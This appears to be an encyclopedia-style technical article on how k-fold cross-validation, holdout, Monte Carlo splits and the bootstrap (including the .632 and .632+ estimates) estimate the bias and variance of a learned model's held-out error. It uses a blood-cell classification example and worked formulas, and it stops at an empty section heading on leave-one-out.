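# K-fold cross-validation and the bootstrap as estimates of the variance of a learned system's held-out performance

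## What a held-out score estimates and why it varies

Cross-validation and the bootstrap are statistical methods for estimating how well a machine-learning system will perform on data outside its training set, and how uncertain that estimate is. Both reuse one collection of examples many times, usually by training on part of it and testing on the rest. The methods are needed because a flexible program can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace k-fold cross-validation to papers by Stone and Geisser in the mid-1970s and its bootstrap counterpart to Efron in 1983.

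Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 photographs of blood cells that a specialist has labelled healthy or abnormal. It trains a classifier on some of them, tests it on the rest, and reports an accuracy of 80%. With a different 1,000 photographs, the accuracy might have been 78% or 83%. It would also have changed if the laboratory had split the same photographs differently between training and testing, or had started training from another random seed.

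The learning procedure is everything that turns training data into a trained model, including any tuning of settings. A held-out score is a trained model's average loss, or its accuracy, on examples it did not train on. A classifier's loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so an accuracy of 80% is an average loss of 0.20.

### Three targets

The laboratory's 80% could be an estimate of the risk of the trained model: the average loss that this one model would have on an unlimited supply of new cells. Write f for the model, L for the loss and (x, y) for a new example with its correct label. Then

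R(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ], with f held fixed.

A held-out score could also estimate the expected risk, which is the average of R(f) over all the training sets of a given size that the laboratory might have collected. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, average over the random seeds as well. The expected risk depends on the learning procedure, the source of the data and the number of training examples, but not on which examples the laboratory collected.

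Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, used two products to explain the difference between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning procedure. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and installs it in the instrument, so the company needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells an e-mail program with a junk filter includes the learning procedure in the product, because the filter will keep relearning from the messages each user flags. That company needs to know how good the procedure's models tend to be.

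With a small dataset, the instrument maker's question is often the harder one, even though the model already exists and can be examined. The maker will want to train the final model on all 1,000 photographs, which leaves none to test it on. Dietterich described the usual solution, which is to estimate how accurate the learning procedure is when given training sets of about this size, and to use that estimate as a prediction of the final model's accuracy.

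For linear regression fitted by least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that the cross-validation score has a larger mean squared error as an estimate of the fitted model's risk than as an estimate of the expected risk. In that setting the score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the fitted line and the data, while the fitted model's risk depends only on its coefficients. By a classical result, residuals and coefficients are independent once the input values are fixed, so the score contains no information about whether chance has given the analyst an unusually good fit.

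How much this matters elsewhere depends on the learner. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the two targets are practically interchangeable for confidence intervals when the learner's risk converges faster than 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. Random forests with many input features usually converge more slowly, and for them the difference between the targets can be substantial.

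There is also a target that hardly anyone would ask for by name. Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models, each on 900 of the photographs, and tests each on the remaining 100. The average risk of the K models fitted in one such run is

(1/K) × [ R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_K) ].

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, call this the k-fold test error and build their theorems around it. Nobody deploys the ten models, and the quantity changes with the data and the division into folds. But it simplifies proofs. Because the target already includes the risks of the models actually fitted, a proof only has to control how far the observed losses stray from those risks, without describing how the models would have differed on other data. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues class it among the "proxy quantities", stand-ins for which validity is easier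 to prove. An interval proven valid for the stand-in may also work well for the other two targets, but that needs separate checking.

### Four sources of variation

Test-sampling noise arises because the test examples are a finite sample. A model that is right on 80% of all cells can be right on more or fewer than 160 in a particular sample of 200.

Training-sampling noise arises because a different training sample would have produced a different model. It is large for unstable learners, whose models change considerably when a few training examples change. Dietterich gives decision trees as an example. Nadeau and Bengio complained that most significance tests then used to compare learning algorithms did not account for this noise.

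Algorithm noise is the variation in a score that remains when the data stay fixed and only the random elements of training change, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it meets the examples. Much of the theory excludes it. Bayle and colleagues state their results conditional on the random seed, and O'Connell and Speiser require seeds to be fixed or averaged out, so the variances in both papers include variation from new data but not from new seeds.

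Split noise comes from how a fixed dataset happens to be divided into training and test parts. Leave-one-out cross-validation has no split noise because it tests on each example separately, which can be done in only one way. Dietterich's list of four sources of variation includes random mislabelling but not split noise. Wrong labels affect the score through the training and test samples. For example, if 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect two-class classifier will score about 95%.

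Two held-out scores for the same learning program on the same data can differ considerably. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, ran a gradient-boosting program (one that builds many small decision trees in sequence) with its default settings on records of 270 heart patients. Ten-fold cross-validation gave an accuracy of 78.9%, and a single split into training and test data gave 67.8%. The gap combines several effects, including the single split's smaller test sample, its smaller training sample and the luck of how the data were divided.

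Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tried to measure each source of variation separately. On five deep-learning tasks covering images, text and protein binding, they varied each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed, then compared the resulting variances. Resampling the data caused the most variation. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as the order of the training examples. Rerunning the automatic tuning of settings 20 times with everything else fixed caused, on average, about as much variation as changing the starting weights. These contributions are not independent, so they do not add up to the total.

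The "data" entry in Bouthillier and colleagues' ranking combines two sources of variation, because they resampled by bootstrap from a single dataset, which changes the training and test examples together. On the three classification tasks, however, a formula for test-sampling noise alone came close to the observed spread, which suggests that the limited test sample caused most of it. Raste, Singh and Vaughan (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, likewise found that random splitting changed the scores more than randomness in training did, though training randomness had a larger effect for feed-forward neural networks than for tree-based methods.

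### Splitting the variance in two

For a single model tested on fresh examples, the division between test noise and everything else is exact. Write the score as the model's risk plus a deviation caused by the particular test examples. The deviation averages zero whatever the model, so it is uncorrelated with the risk, and the two variances add:

Var(score) = E[ Var(score | model) ] + Var( R(model) ).

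This is the law of total variance. The expected test noise, E[ Var(score | model) ], is the variance from drawing new test examples for a fixed model, averaged over the models the procedure might produce. Var( R(model) ), which Eve and colleagues call training instability, is the variance of those models' true risks. It includes both training-sampling noise and algorithm noise.

The test part is easy to compute for accuracy. If a model is right with probability a on each of m independent test examples, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, and the accuracy has

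standard error = √( a(1 − a) / m ).

With a = 0.80 and m = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.16/1,000) = 0.0126, or about one and a quarter percentage points. This applies only if all 1,000 photographs are available to test a model trained on other data. If the laboratory trains on 800 and tests on 200, the standard error rises to 0.0283.

No such formula exists for the spread of the models' risks, which depends on the learner and the data. Suppose the true accuracies of the possible models have a standard deviation of 0.01, and so a variance of 0.0001. With 200 test examples, the test set contributes a variance of 0.0008. The total is then 0.0009 and the standard deviation of the score is 0.030, so the differences between models contribute little. With 1,000 test examples, the total variance is 0.00026 and the standard deviation is 0.016. With an unlimited test set, the standard deviation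 would still be 0.01 because the models themselves differ.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) derives the same floor for repeated training runs that differ only in their seed. A larger test sample reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the test sample. Once that part is small, comparing two methods more precisely requires more training runs.

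Whether the spread between models counts as error depends on what is being estimated. The instrument maker wants the risk of one particular model, and if that model has its own test set, the score differs from that risk only because of test-sampling noise. For someone judging the learning procedure, the spread between models is also a source of error, and it cannot be estimated from a single trained model.

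O'Connell and Speiser point out that in cross-validation each example is a test item for one model and a training item for others. The scores from ten folds therefore depend on much the same data, so the formula does not carry over by simple division, as if the folds were ten independent experiments.

### The resampling schemes

Holdout is the simplest scheme. The laboratory shuffles the photographs, trains on 800, tests on the other 200 and reports the score. Holdout needs only one round of training, but it never uses most of the photographs for testing.

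For K-fold cross-validation, the laboratory shuffles the data and splits them into K equal parts, or folds. It sets the first fold aside, trains a model on the rest, records the loss on each example in the first fold, and discards the model. It repeats this for every other fold and averages the 1,000 losses, one for each example. According to Wright and colleagues, 3, 5 and 10 folds are common choices.

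Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K to its maximum, the number of examples. With 1,000 photographs, this means training 1,000 models, each on 999 photographs, and testing each on the one left out. Repeated k-fold cross-validation keeps K small but runs the whole procedure several times, reshuffling the data each time, and averages over all the runs.

Monte Carlo cross-validation, also called subsampling or repeated holdout, fixes the sizes of the two parts, say 800 and 200, and draws a new random division each time. The divisions are independent, so the analyst can stop after any number of them, but they use the data unevenly. After ten divisions, some photographs have been in the test part four or five times, while about 107 of the 1,000 (a share of 0.8¹⁰) have never been in it.

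Two different procedures are called the bootstrap. In the refitting bootstrap, the laboratory draws 1,000 photographs with replacement from its 1,000, so some appear repeatedly and others not at all. It trains on the drawn set, duplicates included, and tests on the photographs left out (the out-of-bag examples). It repeats this perhaps 50 or 100 times and averages the results. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) described bootstrap estimates of prediction error as smoothed versions of cross-validation.

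The share of examples left out follows from a short calculation. One draw misses a given photograph with probability 1 − 1/n. All n draws are independent, so they all miss it with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 as n grows.

For n = 1,000, the exact value is 0.3677. On average, a bootstrap sample contains about 632 distinct photographs and leaves about 368 for testing. The number left out varies between samples, with a standard deviation of about 10, whereas the other schemes fix the size of the test part in advance.

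The test-set bootstrap involves no retraining. The laboratory takes the 200 losses from the holdout test, draws 200 of them with replacement, averages the draws, and repeats this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of those averages estimates only the test-sampling noise. For plain accuracy it reproduces the binomial formula's result, 0.0283 in the example, so the method is more useful for scores that have no simple formula.

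| Scheme, with 1,000 examples | Models trained | Training examples per model | Test examples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, 80/20 | 1 | 800 | 200 |
| 10-fold cross-validation | 10 | 900 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 10-fold, repeated 5 times | 50 | 900 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo, 80/20, 25 divisions | 25 | 800 | 200 |
| Refitting bootstrap, 50 samples | 50 | 1,000 draws, about 632 distinct | about 368 |
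| Test-set bootstrap after holdout | no further models | 800 | 200, resampled |

Except for the test-set bootstrap, which reuses a finished model, these schemes all score models trained on fewer distinct examples than are available. Their average score is therefore usually slightly worse than that of a model trained on all the data.

Tuning should use only the training part of the data. If the laboratory tries 50 equally good settings, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the best score on the 200 test photographs, that score would be about 86% if the 50 scores varied independently. In practice, systems trained with different settings make many of the same mistakes, so the inflation is normally smaller but still present. Eve and colleagues count hyperparameter search, early stopping and the choice of a checkpoint as parts of the learning procedure, provided they use only training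 data. Wright and colleagues recommend nested resampling for this purpose. Within each training part, an inner round of cross-validation picks the settings. The laboratory then retrains with those settings on the whole training part and scores the result on the outer test fold. The score then measures the whole procedure, including tuning, and the ten outer folds may well end up with ten different settings.

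In their standard form, all of these methods also assume that the examples are independent draws from one source, which photographs of blood cells may not be. If the 1,000 photographs come from 100 patients, ten from each, a random split will put cells from the same patient in both the training and test sets, and the score will partly reflect how well the model recognises patients. Even when the two sets have no patients in common, correlated errors within each patient increase the standard error. In the extreme case, where the model gets all ten of a patient's cells right or all ten wrong, the 1,000 photographs are only as informative as 100 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.04 instead of 0.0126. The usual remedy is to assign whole patients to folds.

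### Three meanings of "the variance"

A bare "80% ± 2%" can refer to any of three quantities.

A standard error is supposed to capture the variance of the estimate. If the laboratory repeated its whole study many times, each time with 1,000 new photographs and a new random split, this would be the variance of the final scores. O'Connell and Speiser define it this way, over the data and the splits jointly, and distinguish it from the variance over new datasets when the pattern of splits stays fixed. The laboratory cannot observe either variance directly because it has only one dataset.

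A single run of K-fold cross-validation shows how much scores vary within that run. In a ten-fold run with tuning on the heart-disease data, Wright and colleagues report accuracies of 66.7%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 100% on four of the folds, and an average of 83.3% over all ten. The individual scores come from small test folds and vary far more than the average does. In the blood-cell example, test sampling alone would give fold scores on 100 photographs a standard deviation of about 0.04, while the losses on individual photographs, each 0 or 1, have a standard deviation of 0.4. Estimating the average's standard error from either figure requires further assumptions, because the folds share training data.

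The laboratory can also observe the spread over repeated runs on the same data by reshuffling its 1,000 photographs, rerunning ten-fold cross-validation, and comparing the final averages. These averages may differ by only a few tenths of a point. The differences come from split noise, plus algorithm noise if the seeds change too. Averaging more runs can make the effect of both as small as the laboratory likes, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only these 1,000 photographs.

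## How fold count and bootstrap sampling shift the average score

Averaging more runs also does not remove a systematic error. The laboratory scores models trained on fewer photographs than the final model will be, so their average score usually slightly understates the final model's performance. O'Connell and Speiser account for this by defining the target of k-fold and Monte Carlo cross-validation as the expected risk at the training size each procedure uses. Five-fold cross-validation on 1,000 photographs therefore gives an unbiased estimate for models trained on 800. For a model trained on all 1,000, the bias equals the improvement that training on the other 200 photographs would bring.

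### Bias from smaller training sets

A learning curve shows how the expected risk changes with the number of training examples, m. Suppose the laboratory has only 200 photographs, and its procedure has an expected risk of

0.10 + 4/m.

The procedure's expected risk after training on m examples is 0.10 + 4/m, where 0.10 is the error that would remain with unlimited training data and 4/m is the added error from having only m examples. The expected risk is 0.120 when the procedure is trained on all 200 photographs, and the resampling schemes give higher averages.

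| Scheme, with 200 examples | Training examples per model | Average error | Excess over 0.120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold cross-validation | 100 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| 5-fold, or an 80/20 split | 160 | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| 10-fold | 180 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.120 | 0.0001 |
| Refitting bootstrap, if duplicates add nothing | about 127 distinct | 0.132 | 0.012 |

For any curve of the form a + b/m, K-fold cross-validation on n examples has an excess of

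b / ( n(K − 1) ).

Going from two folds to five removes three quarters of the bias, while going from ten to 200 reduces it by only 0.002 here. Repeating the cross-validation with new shuffles does not change the bias, because the training sets stay the same size.

The binomial standard error for an error rate of 0.12 on 200 examples is 0.023. The bias of ten-fold cross-validation is about a tenth of that, while the bias of two-fold cross-validation is nearly as large as the standard error.

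Removing examples can also change the class proportions in the training data, which causes a separate bias. Kohavi (1995), in *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, gave an extreme example using Fisher's iris data, which contain 50 flowers from each of three species. His classifier ignored the measurements and always predicted the most common species in its training set, so its accuracy should be one third. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives 0%, because removing one flower leaves 49 of its species and 50 of each of the others, so the classifier never predicts the right one. Random splits with a third of the data held out gave an average of 21.68%. The usual remedy is stratification, which gives every fold the same class proportions as the whole dataset, but leave-one-out can't be stratified.

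### The out-of-bag, .632 and .632+ estimates

For the refitting bootstrap, write Eᵢ for the average loss on example i over all the bootstrap samples that left it out. The out-of-bag estimate is then

E_oob = (1/n) × (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ).

Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, call this the leave-one-out bootstrap. It tends to be too high, since each model has seen only about 63.2% of the examples. The training error, e, which is the average loss of the full-data model on its own training examples, tends to be too low. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, proposed averaging the two:

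E.632 = 0.368 e + 0.632 E_oob.

He justified these weights with an argument he described as weak, based on the distance from a test example to the nearest training example. The distance is the share of the population that lies closer. A training example is at distance zero from the training set, and a new example is on average about 1/n away. A bootstrap sample has only about 0.632n distinct examples, so an out-of-bag example is about 1/(0.632n) away. If the error rises linearly with distance, starting from e at distance zero, then the gap E_oob − e is too large by a factor of 1/0.632. Multiplying the gap by 0.632 gives e + 0.632(E_oob − e), the formula above.

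In the photograph example, a training error of 0.10 makes the correction exact: 0.368 × 0.10 + 0.632 × 0.1316 = 0.120. But flexible learners usually have training errors well below the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the classifier memorised its training set, its training error would be zero and the .632 estimate would fall to 0.083.

Efron and Tibshirani designed the .632+ rule for such learners. It gives more weight to the out-of-bag error when the learner overfits more. To put overfitting on a scale, they estimate the no-information error rate γ, the error the model would have if the inputs revealed nothing about the labels. This is the average loss over all n² pairings of a prediction with a label. With two classes, if a share p of the labels and a share q of the predictions belong to class 1, then

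γ = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

The rest of the rule is

R = (E_oob − e) / (γ − e),

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 R),

E.632+ = (1 − w) e + w E_oob.

With no overfitting, R is 0 and the result is the .632 estimate. When the out-of-bag error E_oob equals the no-information rate γ, R and w are both 1, and the training error e gets no weight. In small samples R can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so the rule caps E_oob at γ and sets R to 0 if either E_oob or γ is no greater than e.

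### A test with random labels

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the label of the closest training example. Its training error is zero, because each training example is closest to itself. If the labels are coin flips, the true error is 0.5 whatever the classifier does, and the out-of-bag error is also about 0.5. The .632 estimate is 0.632 × 0.5 = 0.316, so the classifier appears to be right 68% of the time. For .632+, γ = 0.5, so R = 1 and w = 1, and the estimate is 0.5.

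That calculation uses the average values of E_oob and γ. Efron and Tibshirani's simulations of this classifier show that the correction is only partial on actual small datasets. Each column of the table covers 200 simulated datasets. The entries are average estimates, with the root-mean-square error relative to the risk of the model trained on each dataset in brackets.

| Estimate | Real signal, n = 14 | Random labels, n = 14 | Real signal, n = 20 | Random labels, n = 20 |
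|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 0.293 | 0.500 | 0.418 | 0.500 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.287 (0.151) | 0.496 (0.168) | 0.419 (0.123) | 0.513 (0.136) |
| 5-fold | 0.297 (0.155) | 0.490 (0.163) | 0.423 (0.134) | 0.508 (0.139) |
| Out-of-bag | 0.303 (0.122) | 0.491 (0.132) | 0.424 (0.095) | 0.507 (0.097) |
| .632 | 0.192 (0.129) | 0.310 (0.207) | 0.268 (0.162) | 0.320 (0.190) |
| .632+ | 0.257 (0.120) | 0.413 (0.128) | 0.380 (0.099) | 0.439 (0.092) |

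With random labels, .632+ averages 0.413 and 0.439 because of the cap, γ. For this classifier γ equals 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.5 and averages 0.464 for 14 coin flips. The cap therefore lowers high estimates and leaves low ones unchanged. This makes the average worse but most individual estimates better, since the cap is close to the true error. The uncorrected out-of-bag error does about as well as .632+ in all four columns, and its average is much closer to the true error.

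The .632+ estimate can also be too low when a classifier memorises its training data but has a low error rate. If the photograph classifier had zero training error and its two classes were balanced, R would be only 0.26 and the estimate would be 0.092, still well below 0.120.

### What the comparison studies found

Efron's 1983 study used five artificial two-class problems with 14 or 20 training examples each. Four used linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, and one used stepwise logistic regression. He simulated at least 100 datasets per problem and drew 200 bootstrap samples from each dataset (100 for the logistic regression problem). Leave-one-out cross-validation was nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely between datasets. Its mean squared error ranged from 0.0126 to 0.0280, against 0.0094 to 0.0138 for the .632 bootstrap estimate.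 On two of the problems, leave-one-out was less accurate than the raw training error. Efron recommended .632 only "with caution, pending further numerical and theoretical study", and none of his five problems involved a learner that memorises its data.

Kohavi tested cross-validation and the bootstrap on real data, with more than half a million runs of two learners, C4.5, which builds decision trees, and naive Bayes, which treats the input features as independent within each class. He used six datasets with over 500 examples each and a seventh with random labels. He drew a small training set from each dataset, estimated accuracy from it with each method, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the remaining examples, repeating this 50 times. Cross-validation clearly underestimated accuracy with two and five folds, was reasonably good with ten, and was almost unbiased with 20. Stratification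 reduced the underestimation. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, it raised the estimated accuracy by 2.8 points with two folds and 1.9 with five.

The .632 bootstrap varied little in Kohavi's runs and was almost unbiased on three datasets, but it overestimated C4.5's accuracy on the vehicle data by 9.8 percentage points. Cross-validation estimates for C4.5 had high variance with two folds, and with leave-one-out on three of the seven datasets. Kohavi recommended stratified ten-fold cross-validation for choosing between models, even when there is enough computing power to run more folds. This advice is specific to model selection, where he was willing to accept some bias in return for lower variance, provided the bias affects all the candidates about equally.

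Kohavi's results prompted Efron and Tibshirani to return to the problem and develop .632+. They ran 24 experiments with training sets of 14 to 100 examples, five kinds of classifier and 50 bootstrap samples per dataset. The out-of-bag estimate typically had a standard deviation 0.79 times that of leave-one-out, which they equate with having 60% more data, and its average was about 7% higher. The .632+ estimate had a median root-mean-square error 0.78 times that of leave-one-out. The ratio was 0.72 when error was measured against the expected risk instead of the risk of the trained model. Part of this advantage comes from the cap, especially in the seven experiments where the labels carried no information.

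The bootstrap's gain over cross-validation also depends partly on how many models each method averages. In the four nearest-neighbour experiments, a single run of five-fold cross-validation varied about as much as leave-one-out, with standard deviations of 0.139 to 0.167 compared with 0.133 to 0.169. Averaging five-fold over ten random partitions, which takes 50 model fits like the bootstrap, lowered the range to 0.117 to 0.144. The out-of-bag estimate varied even less, at 0.097 to 0.134.

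Kohavi chose training sizes at which the learning curve was still falling, as did Efron and Tibshirani, because the biases would otherwise have been too small to study. Their figures are therefore a poor guide to the bias on a large dataset where the curve has flattened.

Later comparisons have mostly favoured ten-fold cross-validation. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues cite Kohavi, Molinaro and colleagues (2005) and Kim (2009) for a consensus that ten-fold cross-validation, single or repeated, generally gives reliable point estimates. The finding that small fold counts make the score pessimistic has held up, and it follows from the learning curve. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, for learners that meet fairly mild conditions, no smaller number of folds gives a less variable score than leave-one-out, which contradicts the belief that its low bias must come with high variance.

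### Duplicated examples in a bootstrap sample

The bootstrap figure of 0.132 in the photograph example depends on the assumption that a second copy of a photograph neither helps nor harms. This is true for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, because the copy sits at the same point with the same label. For many other learners, the copies give some photographs more weight than others, which uses the data less efficiently.

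The simplest case is a model that predicts the mean of its training labels. If the labels have variance σ², the mean of n fresh ones has variance σ²/n. The mean of a bootstrap sample has variance

σ²(2 − 1/n) / n,

or nearly twice as much, so it is only as precise as a mean of n/2 fresh labels. Efron showed that the out-of-bag error closely matches the result of cross-validation that trains on random halves of the data. For a learner that behaves this way, the bootstrap average in the photograph example would be about 0.140, the same as for two-fold cross-validation.

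Duplicates can also change the effect of a setting. A three-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among the three closest training examples. The closest example in a bootstrap sample has about a 42% chance of appearing there at least twice. It then has at least two of the three votes, so the classifier behaves as if it used one neighbour. Similarly, a decision tree limited to leaves of at least five examples can have leaves with only two or three distinct examples.

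Tuning inside the bootstrap sample causes a more serious problem. Suppose the laboratory chooses the number of neighbours by ten-fold cross-validation within each sample of 200 draws, and assigns the draws to inner folds at random. A photograph in the inner test fold then has a copy in the inner training part with probability of about

1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 0.59.

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the copy and repeats its label. Even with random labels, its inner error would be about 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.20, whereas a test on points without copies would give 0.5. Classifiers that use more neighbours benefit less from the copies, so tuning tends to favour one neighbour whether or not that suits the data. Early stopping on a random part of the bootstrap sample has the same flaw.

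None of this affects the out-of-bag photographs, so the outer score is still a valid score for the models the laboratory trained. But those models are badly tuned, so the final model, tuned on 200 photographs without copies, will probably do better than that score. Wright and colleagues advise extra caution with duplicates in this kind of nested resampling. One solution is to keep all copies of a photograph in the same inner fold. Another is to draw about 127 of the 200 photographs without replacement, which gives training sets with the same number of distinct photographs and no copies.

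### Checking the slope and the sample size

Running both two-fold and ten-fold cross-validation, with several reshuffles of each, gives a rough check on the bias. If the learning curve has the form a + b/m, the bias of the ten-fold score is one eighth of the gap between the two averages. In the photograph example the gap is 0.0178, which gives the correct bias of 0.0022. The gap is a noisy estimate when the dataset is small, so it works better as a warning than as a correction. Efron and Tibshirani tried several more careful bias corrections for the out-of-bag estimate and found that these lost about half of the reduction in variance.

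How much the number of folds matters depends on the size of the dataset. With 2,000 photographs and the same learning curve, cross-validation overestimates the error by 0.002 with two folds and by 0.0005 with five. Both are small compared with the binomial standard error of 0.007, so the number of folds can be chosen to limit training time. If a learner's error fell only as 1/√m, the bias would shrink no faster than the standard error, and more data would not make it relatively smaller.

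Accuracy can also fall as the training set grows. Kohavi found a drop of more than four percentage points for naive Bayes on the vehicle data. In such a case, small training sets make the score optimistic.

When the laboratory is choosing between two procedures, it needs to compare how quickly their expected risks fall as the training set grows. Suppose a rival procedure has an expected risk of 0.12 + 1/m. With all 200 photographs the rival is worse, at 0.125 against 0.120. Two-fold cross-validation trains on only 100, where the rival is better, at 0.130 against 0.140, so it would on average favour the wrong procedure. The out-of-bag estimate would too, at about 0.128 against 0.132. Ten-fold cross-validation trains on 180 and ranks them correctly.

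## How fold count and bootstrap sampling change the variance of the estimate

The bias of a cross-validation score depends mainly on how many examples each model trains on. Its variance also depends on how evenly the scheme uses the examples. Suppose one of the laboratory's 1,000 photographs has the wrong label. In ten-fold cross-validation, it will probably count as an error when its own fold is the test fold, and it may slightly worsen the other nine models, which all train on it. O'Connell and Speiser start from an example's two roles, in testing and in training, and derive a formula for the variance that covers all the usual schemes.

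### Two roles for each example

Each example i has a test weight vᵢ, which is its share of all the test evaluations in a run, and a training weight wᵢ, which is its share of all the training. Each set of weights adds up to 1. In ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 photographs, the laboratory tests every photograph once and trains nine models on it, so both weights are 1/1,000 for every photograph.

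How much an example matters in each role depends on the learner, the loss and the source of the data. Its test influence is the average loss on that example, over models trained on other random examples. A blurred photograph has a high test influence because most models get it wrong. Its training influence is the change in a model's expected risk when this example takes the place of a random one in the training set, multiplied by the size of that set. A mislabelled photograph will usually have a positive training influence, and a clear picture of a rare cell type a negative one. The formula needs three constants:

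V_test = the variance of the test influence across examples,

V_train = the variance of the training influence across examples,

C = the covariance between an example's two influences.

The variance of the score is then

Var(score) = V_test × E[Σvᵢ²] + V_train × E[Σwᵢ²] + 2C × E[Σvᵢwᵢ] + interactions,

where the sums run over all n examples and E averages over the random splits. The interactions are effects that depend on two or more examples jointly. For instance, models might classify one odd photograph correctly only if a similar one is in the training set. Together these terms are never negative. The formula is exact at any sample size if all the training sets in a run have the same size. Bootstrap samples vary in how many distinct examples they contain, so for them only the first three terms carry over, as an approximation and under an extra condition on how the learner responds to duplicates.

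In large samples, V_train and C vanish if the learner minimises the same smooth loss that the laboratory reports, as when logistic regression is scored by its own log-loss. This is because a small change to the model makes almost no difference to the expected loss at its minimum. With other losses, the training terms can be large and can have either sign. O'Connell and Speiser simulated a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of nearby training outcomes. When they scored its predicted probabilities by the Brier score (the squared gap between the probability and the 0-or-1 outcome), the training terms made up 45% of the variance excluding interactions. When they used squared error on a continuous outcome, C was negative, and the training terms reduced that variance by about a third.

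### Equal and unequal weights

Shares that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. K-fold cross-validation makes them equal by design, whatever the number of folds or repetitions. All three sums are then 1/n, and the variance apart from interactions is

(V_test + V_train + 2C) / n.

In Monte Carlo cross-validation, chance determines how much each photograph counts toward the score. With five independent 80/20 splits, each photograph is tested once on average, as in five-fold cross-validation, but it has a 33% chance of never being tested, a 41% chance of being tested once, and a 26% chance of being tested two or more times.

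This unevenness adds variance, which O'Connell and Speiser call the imbalance penalty. If a run trains S models and puts a share p of the data in each training set and q = 1 − p in each test set, the penalty is

K-fold: 0,

Monte Carlo: [ (p/q) V_test + (q/p) V_train − 2C ] / (nS),

refitting bootstrap: [ (p/q) V_test + V_train − 2C ] / (nS), with p = 0.632 and q = 0.368.

The covariance has a minus sign because an example that appears in more test sets appears in fewer training sets. The table gives the V_test part of the penalty as a percentage of V_test/n, its value under k-fold cross-validation.

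| Models trained | Monte Carlo, 80/20 | Refitting bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 172% |
| 5 | 80% | 34% |
| 25 | 16% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 4% | 1.7% |

A single 80/20 split, called the holdout method, leaves 200 of 1,000 photographs for testing. This makes the variance of the estimate five times as large as it would be with all 1,000 tested.

The penalty grows as the test set shrinks. With 90/10 divisions, p/q is 9, so using ten divisions adds 90% to the test part of the variance. In the squared-error simulation with 250 examples, ten such divisions gave a variance of 0.0515, while ten-fold cross-validation gave 0.0211. Both schemes train ten models on 225 examples each. The increase is larger than 90% because the negative C both lowers the k-fold variance and raises the penalty.

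### Sampling variance and split noise

The total variance can also be divided by source. Sampling variance comes from the draw of the dataset, and it is what would remain if the laboratory averaged the score over every possible division of its photographs. The rest is split noise. For K-fold cross-validation repeated R times with fresh shuffles,

Var(score) = sampling variance + (split noise of one run) / R.

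This equation is exact. All schemes with the same fixed training size have the same sampling variance, so they differ only in split noise. In k-fold cross-validation, the equal weights remove the largest part of the split noise. The rest comes from the interactions, because the shuffle decides which pairs of examples share a fold, and no model trains on one member of such a pair and is tested on the other.

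Burman (1989), in *A Comparative Study of Ordinary Cross-Validation*, had already found that the number of repetitions in a bias-corrected version of repeated k-fold cross-validation affects only a small term of order 1/n² in his expansion. O'Connell and Speiser obtain the same order for the split noise when the interactions are small enough.

Their simplest example is a model that predicts every new value by the mean of its training values and is scored by squared error. If the data are n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, ordinary algebra gives the exact variance. The model for each fold predicts the mean of the other folds. The distance from a fold's own mean to that prediction is K/(K − 1) times its distance to the overall mean. The score is therefore

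(1/n) × [ W + (K/(K − 1))² B ],

where W is the sum of squares within folds and B is the sum of squares between folds. These are independent, with n − K and K − 1 degrees of freedom, and for such data a sum of squares with d degrees of freedom has variance 2d. It follows that

Var(score) = (2/n²) × [ n − K + K⁴/(K − 1)³ ].

For n = 100 this gives the first four rows of the table. A similar calculation gives the Monte Carlo rows.

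| Scheme, n = 100 | Models trained | Variance | Split noise included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0018 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 0.0210 | 0.0002 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 0.0207 | 0.0001 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 0.0206 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo, 80/20, 5 divisions | 5 | 0.0371 | 0.0164 |
| Monte Carlo, 80/20, 100 divisions | 100 | 0.0215 | 0.0008 |

Two-fold cross-validation has the largest variance of the four fold counts because B depends on only one random number, the gap between the means of the two halves. This gap changes with every shuffle, and the score multiplies its square by four. One run of five-fold cross-validation has a slightly smaller variance than 100 Monte Carlo splits with the same training size, and it takes a twentieth of the computation.

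### Leave-one-out and overlapping training sets

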